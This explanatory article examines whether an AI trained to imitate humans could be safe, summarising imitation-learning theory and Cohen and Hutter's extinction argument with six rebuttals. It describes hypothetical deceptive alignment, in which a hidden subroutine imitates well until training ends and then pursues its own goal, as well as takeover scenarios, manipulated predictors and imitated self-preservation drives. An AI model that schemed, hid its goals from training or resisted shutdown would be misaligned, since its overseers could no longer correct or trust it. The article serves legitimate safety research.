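# Could an AI that imitates humanity be safe? Human imitation and human-like thinking as design targets

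## What would it mean to build a machine that imitates humanity?

Human imitation is an approach to building safe artificial intelligence. Its proponents would train a machine to do what people do in the same circumstances, rather than give it a goal to pursue by whatever means work. In the most ambitious version, the machine would copy humanity as a whole, meaning everything people have written, made and discovered. Proponents hope that a machine that acts only as people do would be about as dangerous as people are, even if it ran faster and in many copies.

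Whether an AI that imitates humanity could be safe depends on what "imitate" means. It can mean copying a surgeon's manner, as an actor does, or copying a surgeon's skill, as an apprentice does. The technical sense comes from machine learning, in which programs get their behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules.

### Learning from what people did

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A driver who brakes at seven amber lights in ten has a policy for amber lights, even if the driver couldn't state it. Imitation learning means training a machine to choose the actions that a demonstrator, the person or group it copies, would choose in the same situation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls the demonstrator the "expert" and allows for any number of them. In the standard case, the machine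 receives a list of situations, each paired with the action a demonstrator took, and has to approximate the policy behind those actions.

Imitating humans is attractive partly because demonstrations carry knowledge nobody knows how to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which turns imitation into prediction. The machine receives a situation and assigns a probability to every possible action. Training then adjusts the machine to raise the probability of the action the person took. Put exactly, training minimises the average, over all the demonstrations, of

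−log p(human action | situation)

where p is the probability that the machine gave to what the person in fact did. This quantity is the loss. It is zero if the machine gave the person's action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

Suppose that when asked for the capital of Australia, 90% of people write "Canberra" and 10% write "Sydney". A machine that gives these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.9 × (−log 0.9) + 0.1 × (−log 0.1), which is about 0.33 with natural logarithms. A machine that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has a lower loss on the people who write "Canberra" but a much higher loss on the people who write "Sydney", so its average loss is about 0.47.

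| Probability on "Canberra" | Probability on "Sydney" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | infinite |

The machine that is always right about Australia gets the worst score in the table. The lowest score, which is the best, goes to a machine that gives each answer exactly as often as people do, whatever those frequencies are. The target is therefore what people do, including their mistakes, rather than the best action.

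Textbooks can obscure the fact that imitation does not require a good demonstrator. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes behaviour cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally. That assumption is reasonable if the goal is good results, but the formula has no term for quality, so if the demonstrator is flawed, the copy will be too. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that an imitation learner is not generally supposed to outdo its expert.

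The machine has to infer the 90% figure from many demonstrations, each of which shows one choice by one person. For a situation that people rarely meet, there may be one demonstration or none, and the machine has to extrapolate from similar situations. Researchers call situations unlike the training data "out of distribution". A low average loss is weak evidence of how the machine will behave in them, and its own errors can lead to them. *Physical AI* describes a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp leads to a scene that no demonstrator was ever in, so its next action is a guess.

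Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on a website that explains AI alignment (the work of making AI systems act as their designers intend), compares the logarithmic score with an alternative, a contest between two programs. One program produces answers and the other tries to tell them from a human's. The contest exposes some failures that are hard to notice from the logarithmic score. For example, if people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the machine cannot, the second program can detect this by checking the grid. But the contest misses any difference that the second program cannot detect, such as a message hidden in the pixels of a drawing. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability the machine gave to the human's real answer.

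### The contrast with training for results

Reinforcement learning is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, whether or not a person would behave that way. If "Canberra" earns one point and "Sydney" earns none, training pushes the probability of "Canberra" towards 1. If a third answer that no person has ever given earned two points, training would push towards that answer instead, provided the machine happened to produce it. The difference that matters for safety is that imitation learning penalises the machine for moving probability away from what people do, while reinforcement learning does so only to the extent that the score reflects what people do.

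It is hard to write a score that rewards only the behavior a designer wants. In Mace's podcast episode *Imitation Learning*, Amanda Vu describes a researcher who wanted a robot to hammer a nail into wood and scored it by how far the nail went in. The robot learned to smash its own limb into the nail. The team added a term to the score for picking up the hammer, and the robot found a loophole in that too. A robot that copied a carpenter would have had other faults, but copying would have given it no reason to hit the nail with its limb.

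### Language models as imitators

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, usually on a large share of what people have written. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that this is a special case of behaviour cloning, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or fragment of a word. The probability of a whole document is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so a model that minimises its loss word by word also makes the documents that people wrote as probable as it can.

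A base model is a language model that has had this prediction training and no further training. Of existing machines, it comes closest to imitating humanity in the technical sense. It approximates a very large collection of policies, along with a way of picking among them from context, rather than the policy of an average person. The text so far is evidence about who is writing, so a passage from an atlas should raise the probability of "Canberra" well above 0.9, and a page of a schoolchild's homework might lower it.

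### What there is to copy

The smallest target for imitation is one person. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, from researcher Paul Christiano's blog on controlling AI, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. But the user is never in the machine's situation, so Christiano pictures the user operating the machine by remote control, which gives the person's outputs the same format as the machine's.

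Christiano thought the copycat was more sensible than it first appears but still seriously flawed, because machines and people have different abilities. For example, a person might stack blocks in three seconds and succeed in 95% of trials, while a robot needs ten seconds to stack them. A robot that always fails in the way the person sometimes does is doing something the person does in 5% of trials, but the person never stacks the blocks as slowly as the robot would. On that measure, and on several other natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by always failing, even though the user wants it to stack the blocks slowly. The problem is less severe for text, because a language model can output any sentence a person can type. But it remains, since a model that cannot work out a proof can still write something that looks like one.

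A machine could also imitate a group at work, which is a larger target than one person. Michael Cohen's 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes recording people in a house with a computer, treating their keystrokes as the actions and everything they see or hear between keystrokes as the situation. Members of a group can divide labour and correct each other, so the group's policy is not just a collection of individual policies. However, recording a group is expensive, and a machine trained on one household has no demonstrations of what a ministry or a laboratory would do.

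Language models learn from humanity's recorded output for the practical reason that it is large and already exists. But the record is uneven, because people publish the proof that worked and throw away the failed attempts. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish explicit imitation, where the learner has both situations and actions, from implicit imitation, where it has only the sequence of situations and must infer the actions that connect them. The written record allows explicit imitation of typing, since every word is there, but it mostly allows only implicit imitation of discovery, often with large gaps in the sequence.

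The remaining option is to copy the historical process that produced the record. A designer would set up conditions like those in which people came to know what they know, and let something comparable happen again. *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* (Kwa, 2022) starts from the idea that, with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of our evolutionary past, we could rerun human evolution and obtain simulated humans. Kwa offers this as a fallback in case alignment proves intractable, and expects that such training would struggle to compete with ordinary methods. In his sealed-box thought experiment, Steven Byrnes starts later, with finished AIs, and asks whether they would make progress like that of human civilisation if shut away for thousands of simulated years.

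Imitating what humanity has written is importantly different from imitating the process that produced it. A perfect predictor of everything written before 1600 would assign sensible probabilities to sermons, almanacs and letters, but it would not necessarily be able to invent calculus, which nobody had yet written down. The people of 1600 had no text on calculus to copy either, yet their successors invented it.

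### Human-like in what respect?

A machine can resemble people in its output, its reasoning or its motives, and it can easily resemble them in one of these but not another. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both give 408 for 17 × 24, but they work it out in quite different ways. A fraudster and an honest adviser may reason in the same way, and say the same things for years, while wanting different things.

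The training objective scores only the machine's output, not how the machine arrived at its probabilities, so any claim that an imitator reasons as people do, or cares about what people care about, needs further evidence. Matching human output in every possible situation might guarantee that the machine also shares human reasoning and values, but training data never cover every situation. Two machines with the same loss on the training data can still behave differently everywhere else.

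The AI company Conjecture proposes building machines that imitate human reasoning. Its proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, aims for systems whose limits people can predict, built from understandable parts that reason as people do and stay within human ability. Research on inverse reinforcement learning focuses on motive instead, and tries to infer the goal that would explain what a demonstrator did. A machine can then pursue that goal by means the demonstrator never used. This may be useful, but it gives up the restriction to human conduct that made imitation look safe.

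People disagree about how much each kind of likeness matters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to the fear that AI motives will be too alien to be safe, warns against settling the question by appealing to internal mechanisms, because human behaviour also comes from a tangle of mechanisms. He focuses on whether the behaviour of the whole system, including in new situations, diverges from a human-like pattern in ways that would be catastrophic. Image classifiers, for example, fail on some doctored pictures that would fool no person, but they are still reliable enough to use.

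Carlsmith also argues that early training on human text gives a model human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. But a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, as Carlsmith grants, and Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives.

### Where the idea came from

The two technical strands are decades old. Rohatgi and colleagues trace next-word prediction with the logarithmic loss to Claude Shannon's work in 1951 and imitation learning to Dean Pomerleau's in 1988. Neither Shannon nor Pomerleau was proposing a way to make powerful AI safe.

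That proposal developed in early writing on alignment, where "human-imitators" were a standard topic by the mid-2010s. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observed that most machine learning was already imitation, though few people called it that. Object recognisers copied the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems copied translators. Reinforcement learning was the main exception. Christiano expected the problem with scaling up imitation to be that it would stop working and be replaced by something else, not that it would become dangerous. When Cohen's post appeared three years later, one reader replied with links to ten earlier pages on the subject.

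Most of these authors had in mind a person or a small team. No single text seems to have introduced the idea of imitating humanity as a whole. The idea emerged once language models learned from a large share of everything written, and people then began to argue about what such a model was. In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the previous year. Ngo suggested that systems trained mainly to predict would by default lack much of the machinery with which people pursue goals. Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was a mass of memorised shallow patterns and so a poor guide to anything stronger. Yudkowsky also rejected the suggestion that people might rescue the situation with a system that only predicts text, replying that this meant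 trying to get fully general abilities out of text about deep reasoning, and that it did not help.

Cohen later defended the opposite view with Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general intelligence at Google DeepMind. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they reply to six arguments to the contrary.

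## Why might a faithful imitation of people be safe?

In 2019 Michael Cohen wondered whether copies of ordinary people would be enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. *Just Imitate Humans?* frames this as a question about a "singleton", a single power able to coordinate the world and police it against dangerous projects. The copies would have an advantage over the people they came from because they could run much faster than a human thinks and there could be a great many of them.

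### A household at a computer

Members of the recorded household would take turns at the keyboard and, in Cohen's words, "earnestly try to follow instructions". The designer would then pick the most probable policy given the record, from a large set of candidates assumed to include the true one. The designer would freeze this policy so that it stops learning, then put copies of it to work. Cohen's examples of their work include monitoring computers, writing code, hacking, phishing (tricking people into opening harmful files), making money and managing other copies. If there were data from many households, the designer would number them, and an operator could get household 2's response by putting a 2 in front of an observation.

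Cohen also sketched a version that keeps learning. Before each action, the machine estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the people do next. If the estimate is above a threshold, the people choose the action. Otherwise, the machine draws an action from its own prediction of what they would do. The people therefore take over in unfamiliar situations, where a copy is most likely to go wrong. The idea of deferring when uncertain later led to formal guarantees.

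In the discussion under the post, Cohen was fairly sure that seven billion copies could keep the world in order, with one watching each person, and thought that a thousand might be enough. A reader asked why seven billion copies with inhuman values wouldn't themselves be a catastrophe. Cohen answered that the operators would control everything the copies saw, could reward or punish them using little computing time, and could watch all of them at once. Cohen called this "a dictator's dream" and compared the job to keeping order among a vast number of people, which governments have managed before. The reader doubted that anyone had managed it robustly, and worried about what the job would do to the people in charge. The plan offers fairly modest safety, because it replaces the problem of controlling an alien optimiser with that of governing people, at a scale and with powers that no government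 has had.

Readers also worried that a reckless team might build a dangerous AI before anyone could build a safe imitation. An imitation has to get human values more or less right to be safe, while a dangerous AI may need only a rough idea that people have different values from its own and would resist it. Cohen replied that taking over the world would require a good model of how people reason and how to fool them, so the reckless team would face much the same difficulty. But Cohen conceded that for a task like chess, training for results takes far less data than copying people does, so imitation could be safe and still arrive too late to help.

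Cohen also thought that a copy could have slightly wrong values without causing disaster. A reinforcement learner with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it to an extreme, but such a copy still goes about things as people do, lazily and with common sense. It could be indifferent to whether people live only if it were wrong about the people it imitates in a way that the data constantly contradict.

### The argument about extinction

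Cohen and Marcus Hutter later turned this intuition into an argument. Their preprint was circulating by April 2024, and the paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of making everyone else defenceless.
2. If someone did, very few people in that position would accept human extinction.
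3. So a machine that gained total control and then caused or allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, on both counts.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
5. So an advanced imitation learner will probably not cause human extinction.

Step 1 is a fact about history, though one reader of Cohen and Hutter's preprint objected that people have lacked the ability to take over rather than the will, and might behave badly if they had the ability. The argument depends mostly on step 4. Training rewards a low average loss, but the average can be low even if there are rare failures. Suppose that once in every million actions, a machine does something no person would do. Its average loss rises by about 0.000001, which nobody would notice, yet a billion actions would include about a thousand that no person would take.

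Nearly all of those departures would be harmless, such as a wrong word or a garbled sentence, because a machine is very unlikely to take over the world by mistake. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which Cohen co-wrote, relies on the same point for harms that take many coordinated errors. Behaviour without an aim would almost never produce such a pattern of errors, so a machine that reliably produced one would have to be aiming at it in some sense.

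For an imitator to cause extinction, then, something inside it would probably have to aim at control. Cohen and Hutter answer six counterarguments, most of which are accounts of how an imitator could come to contain something with that aim. They wrote all six in their own words, after discussing the issues with several of the people who first made them.

Bengio and colleagues are warier of human likeness than Cohen and Hutter are. They think a machine trained to imitate human writing would plausibly also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and that these drives could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. This doesn't contradict the argument above, which is only about extinction, because a machine could resist being switched off or lie to its users without coming close to killing everyone.

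### The attention director

The oldest of the six comes from *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which discusses the "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. The essay isn't about imitation. People who suggest building an Oracle often say it wouldn't need any goals. Yudkowsky replied that it would need goals "in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what information to gather, which problem-solving strategies to use and how to improve its own code. He claimed that building a safe Oracle was about as hard as the problem its proponents hoped to avoid, not that it was impossible.

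Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. To predict a person well, a machine sometimes has to choose what to pay attention to, and those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of all the world's resources, so the part of the machine that directs its attention will try to take control of them.

Their reply depends on what information that part would need. Suppose the machine is predicting a lawyer's comments on a long contract, and a subroutine (a part of a program that does one job) selects which clauses to process. To choose well, the subroutine needs a model of what its choices do. In the simpler model, which Cohen and Hutter call Model N, choosing clause 14 affects only which calculation happens next and how accurate the prediction is. In the more complex Model M, choosing clause 14 changes the state of a particular computer on Earth,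 which might affect other things on Earth.

Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because the subroutine's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation while it was still running. The subroutine's goal doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. If training favours simple explanations, the subroutine will use Model N, in which its choices cannot affect the outside world.

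Cohen and Hutter argue that understanding Earth isn't enough for the subroutine to plan. It must already understand Earth very well to help predict the people who live there, and Earth includes the computer. But a description of Earth includes only the choices the subroutine really makes, and planning requires knowing what would happen if it chose differently. For that, the model needs an extra rule specifying which computer to alter, and how, for each option under consideration, and the physics of Earth doesn't supply that rule.

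They also consider side channels, the unintended ways a calculation can affect its surroundings, for example by making the hardware misbehave. If the subroutine had observed such an effect, Model N would no longer fit what it had observed. But engineers work hard to prevent accidental effects of this kind, and a subroutine that uses Model N has no reason to cause the first one on purpose.

I think this reply mostly works against the argument as Cohen and Hutter state it.

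The argument is weaker when applied to real networks, because Cohen and Hutter support it by reasoning rather than experiment. A model trained on a lot of text about computers already contains most of what Model M requires, so the extra rule might be short. But training gives no advantage to a rule, however short, that never improves a prediction.

### The Cartesian demon

Christiano's 2016 argument is about an idealised predictor that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so short programs count for much more than long ones. Researchers call this weighting the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior.

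Some short programs generate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which restates Christiano's argument, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few simple rules produce rich patterns. Some of these universes would contain intelligent beings, who might work out that a predictor somewhere is using universes like theirs as hypotheses. They could then broadcast data resembling what such a predictor is likely to be studying. If the data matched well, the predictor would come to rely on their broadcasts for its predictions. At a well-chosen moment, they could broadcast something deliberately wrong, such as an action no human would take, to lead our world to build an AI that serves them. Cohen and Hutter name this argument after Descartes, who worried that a demon might be feeding him all his experiences.

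Cohen and Hutter accept that the demon hypothesis is coherent but think it is needlessly long. The beings would have to pick our world at random from some collection of worlds that are important and open to manipulation. The predictor could use that same collection directly and leave the beings out. If describing the beings and their scheme takes 20 extra bits, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the hypothesis without them.

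Christiano had suggested that the beings might gain an advantage because an ordinary explanation is long, since it has to specify where in the universe the data come from as well as the laws of physics. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to specify the same location, so this gives them no advantage. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano seemed to accept this point when he debated the argument online with Cohen in 2021, but later conversations left his position unclear.

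A defender of the argument can still say that it takes a lot of code to write the idea "important and open to manipulation" directly into a program. A program that simulates a simple universe might need almost no extra code for it, if the universe's inhabitants work the idea out for themselves. Neither side can settle the disagreement by calculation, because it is about the lengths of programs that nobody knows how to write. But the disagreement matters less for existing machines than for the ideal predictor, because a neural network does a limited amount of computation for each word and cannot simulate a universe until a civilisation appears. Christiano considered the argument only possibly correct for the advanced systems that people will actually build.

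### The simplicity of optimality

David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggests that a machine trained to imitate people could learn to plan much better than any person. If some human actions look like good ways to achieve a goal, the simplest explanation may be that they are the best way to achieve it. "Win this game of chess", for example, is a shorter instruction than "play this game as a decent club player would". A machine that learned the simpler explanation would later look for the best plan, which for many goals might begin with taking over the world.

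Cohen and Hutter object that the data rule this explanation out. People who work hard at something, such as polishing the wording of a paper for hours, still don't act as if they would seize control of the planet to make sure of the result. A learner could keep the explanation only for a few special contexts in which every recorded action happened to be optimal. It would then have to model people as planning in a human way everywhere except in those contexts, which is more complicated than modeling them as always planning that way.

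Krueger and Cohen had already discussed this under *Just Imitate Humans?*. Cohen argued that a predictor would immediately rule out any hypothesis that the people it was predicting were dangerously powerful planners, since those people hadn't taken over anything. Krueger called this "a very good argument" without deciding how conclusive it was, but still worried that a neural network might learn planning in general before it learned the limits and shortcuts that make planning human, and would be dangerous in between.

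Cohen accepted that a good imitation of people contains a planner, since people plan, and wanted that planner to be "weak, conservative, lazy". Cohen was also fairly optimistic that training would remove anything more dangerous, as long as people saw only the finished product.

That condition partly addresses Krueger's worry, because a designer who waits until training has finished never uses the network during the dangerous period. The worry remains only if a planner that appears midway through training can protect itself from the rest of training, which the last of the six arguments covers.

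### Character destiny

Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* suggests another route. A model trained on human text comes to treat its own recent output as part of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then continues the text the way such stories usually go, with the AI taking over the world. Branwen thought this plausible enough to write about, but not likely.

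Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data came from humans on Earth, so a good predictor should not give more weight to the hypothesis that a fictional AI is speaking, unless someone deliberately sets up such a story. Their example is ChaosGPT, which a user built on a language model and instructed to destroy humanity. This part of the reply seems too quick, because the instructions that open a chatbot's conversations usually identify the speaker as an AI, and people have written many stories about what AIs do.

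The rest of the reply is better. Even when the model does write the story, it writes what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter ask the reader to imagine writing such a story in an online document whose contents are secretly connected to the internet. Even if the character took over its fictional world, the text of the story would not bring about a real takeover.

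This protects against extinction better than against ordinary crime. Many authors can write a convincing phishing email, and if a program sends a character's email to a real address, the recipient may well open it. The reply also assumes that the model cannot plan better than the authors it imitates.

### The rational subroutine

In a January 2023 Twitter post, Yudkowsky wrote that the point about Oracles ought to be clearer for human-imitators. He argued that if a machine can simulate a human doing mathematics or working out how to achieve a goal, then "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". To get from this to a threat of extinction, Cohen and Hutter add a second step, in which the reasoning subroutine discovers that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends and so takes control.

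One of their two objections is that a machine predicting people must simulate human reasoning, which is decent but a bit lazy. Predicting what a person will do doesn't require the ability to plan with all the resources in the universe.

The other, more basic objection is that a planning subroutine only produces a plan. Its inputs are a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose the machine is imitating someone who wants to manufacture computers and has access to email and a bank account. The subroutine might work out which emails to send and which payments to make, but another part of the machine would have to carry out the plan. The need to imitate people gives no reason for such a part to exist.

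Cohen and Hutter find one case in which producing a plan would also carry it out. A subroutine's output is a set of values in the computer's memory. If someone asked the subroutine to plan using exactly those memory values as its actions, writing down the plan would put it into effect. But no human faces this strange planning problem, so imitating humans would not train the machine to solve it.

The quoted sentence from Yudkowsky is about an ability, and Cohen and Hutter can accept it. They disagree with the added claim that the ability would start pursuing goals of its own. An imitator can contain a working planner that only helps predict what planners do. But later training could then put that planner to other uses.

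### Deceptive alignment

The last argument is adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. In the hypothetical scenario, a goal-directed subroutine appears inside the network during training. It knows that it is part of a program on Earth, that training will change its parameters if the network imitates people poorly, and that people will eventually use the network. So it makes the network imitate people well until training ends. Training therefore leaves the subroutine intact, and afterward it acts on its real goal. On the training data, this network behaves exactly like an honest imitator.

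Cohen and Hutter point out that the original paper argued through examples from reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions do affect what happens to it later. Hubinger has told them that the argument applies to any kind of machine learning, so they construct a version for imitation and answer it.

They first dispute whether the subroutine would have the beliefs attributed to it. Training would keep the subroutine only because it helps with the current prediction, which doesn't require beliefs about anything after the calculation ends. The subroutine doesn't need to believe that it will exist after the next adjustment, or to have any view about what "it" is. This reply is strongest for a machine that knows little about AI. A language model can learn how companies train and release language models, because its training text includes many descriptions of the process. But the text doesn't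 provide a reason to apply those facts to the subroutine's own choices.

Their second reply is that the subroutine couldn't protect itself even if it had these beliefs. Some part of the network, which Cohen and Hutter call the subimitator, must work out what a human would do. During training, the scheming subroutine's only useful job is to approve the subimitator's answer every time, which requires no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the subroutine with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions that the subimitator misses.

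The subroutine also cannot steer the adjustments to its own parameters. It can in effect only approve or refuse, and refusing makes the imitation worse, which makes larger changes more likely. If it approves, Cohen and Hutter think the resulting adjustments are still very unlikely to be zero.

But they can still be very small. Suppose an internal switch gives weight g to the subimitator's answer and the remaining weight to the subroutine's own. For the standard S-shaped switch, the sensitivity of g to its input is g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999. A switch firmly set to "approve" therefore passes back very little of the signal that would change whatever set it. The wearing away would then have to come mainly from the other pressures, such as the competition for useful parameters and the penalty that designers often add to shrink parameters that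 don't reduce the loss.

The subroutine might also share its parameters with the subimitator. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network trained to name both the subject of a picture and the artist behind a recording. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gets worse at recordings, because the shared parameters specialise in pictures. They expect scheming to decay in the same way when only imitation improves the score. But they admit that the result depends on how engineers build the network, and that their argument is not conclusive. It gives a reason to expect honest imitation, but does not show how quickly scheming would disappear or whether it would disappear completely.

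Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor designed to avoid this problem. It treats a sentence such as "the bridge is safe" as evidence that someone wrote it, and separately estimates whether the bridge is safe, rather than imitating the text. They argue that dangerous versions of this predictor are rare at every level of loss, and that training doesn't directly favour them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They still acknowledge a concern that a hidden optimiser could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They think it would have to either reveal itself in those explanations or keep up a pattern of coordinated errors that would be hard to sustain.

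### Which replies depend on imitation alone?

The reply to the Cartesian demon is about how a predictor weighs explanations of its data, which later training for results would not change. The other five replies depend much more on the AI being trained only to imitate.

The attention director can ignore the outside world because nothing outside the calculation affects its success. If training rewards a machine for getting a customer to click or a program to run, its choices visibly affect the outside world, and Model N no longer fits the evidence. Cohen's 2019 version that keeps learning also needs some care, since its actions can influence the situations it later learns from. Bengio and colleagues exclude this kind of feedback by training each predictor on a fixed dataset.

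The reply to Krueger relies on superhuman planning being a poor fit to human data, but under reinforcement learning, planning better than a human raises the score. Reinforcement learning also weakens the reply to Branwen, because a machine that has learned strategies no author knows could put a working one into a story. It weakens the reply to Yudkowsky too, because training for results can connect a planning subroutine to real actions and reward it when the plans succeed.

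The risk of deceptive alignment changes the most when a model is scored on results rather than imitation. A subroutine that merely approves of imitating humans doesn't help a model imitate them, but one that plans over many steps may help it score well on results. Training would then tend to strengthen that subroutine, and the examples in Hubinger's original paper would apply directly.

The argument that faithful imitation is safe has limited application to current products. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all leading language models as reinforcement learners trained with a KL penalty, which discourages them from moving their probabilities away from those of a purely predictive base model. They argue that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without placing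 heavy burdens on imitation learners. Under their description of current models, the lighter rules would cover base models but none of the leading systems built from them.

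## What has been proved about imitating machines?

Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction is informal, and it depends on the machine imitating people well. Theorists have proved a good deal about when a machine can do that. They began with the problem that small mistakes lead to bigger ones, which roboticists met long before anyone connected imitation with the risk of extinction.

### Compounding error

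If a machine that copies a driver picks a wrong action on 1% of steps, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps (1 − 0.99^100). A single error may do little harm itself, but it can lead to more. If the machine drifts onto the verge, where the driver never went, it has no demonstrations to copy, and its error rate may be far above 1% from then on.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out the worst case in 2010. Let T be the number of steps and ε the machine's average error rate in the situations that the demonstrator visits. An error can spoil at most the steps that remain. If errors fall evenly across the task, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is about T²ε/2. If they all fall on the first step, the bound is T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 100,000, T²ε is 10, while a machine whose errors had no effect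 on later steps would make 0.01 errors on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that the bound is tight, so copying does go this badly on some tasks.

Their remedy, DAgger, starts by training the machine on ordinary demonstrations. The machine then performs the task itself, and the demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the machine reached. The designer adds these examples to the data, retrains the machine and repeats the process.

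Ross and colleagues tried this in a racing game where a badly steered kart falls off the floating track. Plain copying did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a second game, a copy of an expert player kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

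Asking the demonstrator lowers the bound to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. When mistakes are easy to repair, u is small and the improvement is large. Irreversible mistakes matter most for safety, but for them u can be as large as T, which leaves the bound no better than before.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the usual view for over a decade, that plain copying suits only short tasks, came partly from how researchers measured error. The classical analysis counts wrong actions one at a time. The logarithmic loss, added up over an episode, measures the probability that the machine gave to everything the demonstrator did in that episode, so a low loss constrains whole sequences of actions. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation,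 and the machine uses one set of parameters throughout, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in an episode, and asking for help along the way brings no further improvement in general. People are less consistent, and for a demonstrator who varies, the paper proves that growth with T² is unavoidable in the worst case, though growth with T is possible if mistakes are recoverable.

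This is fairly good news for language models, which minimise the logarithmic loss and choose from a finite vocabulary. It is less useful for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors there can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrations are infinitely long. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore studies changes outside the learning procedure, such as having the robot commit to several actions at a time.

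The good news also depends on the machine being able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, which no existing machine can do for a human. Rohatgi and colleagues see little hope that an efficient method could otherwise keep errors from growing with the length of the text, at least in the worst case. They left open whether access to the demonstrator would help.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a machine can learn to imitate a demonstrator without representing the demonstrator's policy, if it can ask the demonstrator during the task. It only needs to represent how well things would turn out if the demonstrator took over after each action. They also prove that recorded demonstrations alone are not enough for this. In their experiments, the method's advantage over plain copying and DAgger was largest when the learner's network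 was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

However, a machine trained this way matches the demonstrator's results, possibly through different behavior. That is enough for someone who only wants a competent robot, but it weakens the argument that the robot is safe because it acts only as people do.

### Asking when the leading models disagree

All of these guarantees concern tasks that restart, as when the kart is put back on the track for a new lap. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda sought guarantees for a machine whose task never restarts. Their example is an imitation sales representative who emails potential clients, because a relationship with a client can't be reset. The machine they describe learns while it acts and asks the demonstrator when it is unsure, which was the idea behind Cohen's 2019 proposal.

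The machine starts with a possibly infinite list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a complete policy and has a weight for how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the machine multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. It doesn't learn from its own actions, because they aren't evidence about the demonstrator.

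At each step, the machine ranks the models by weight and keeps the leading ones. The designer chooses a number α that determines how many it keeps. With α at 0.01, the machine keeps a model if it has at least 1% of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The machine then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. Unless the leading models agree completely, these probabilities sum to less than 1, and the machine uses the remainder as its probability of asking the demonstrator to choose.

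Suppose the machine imitates someone answering invitations, and two models lead.

| | Accept | Decline | Postpone | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | – |
| Machine | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

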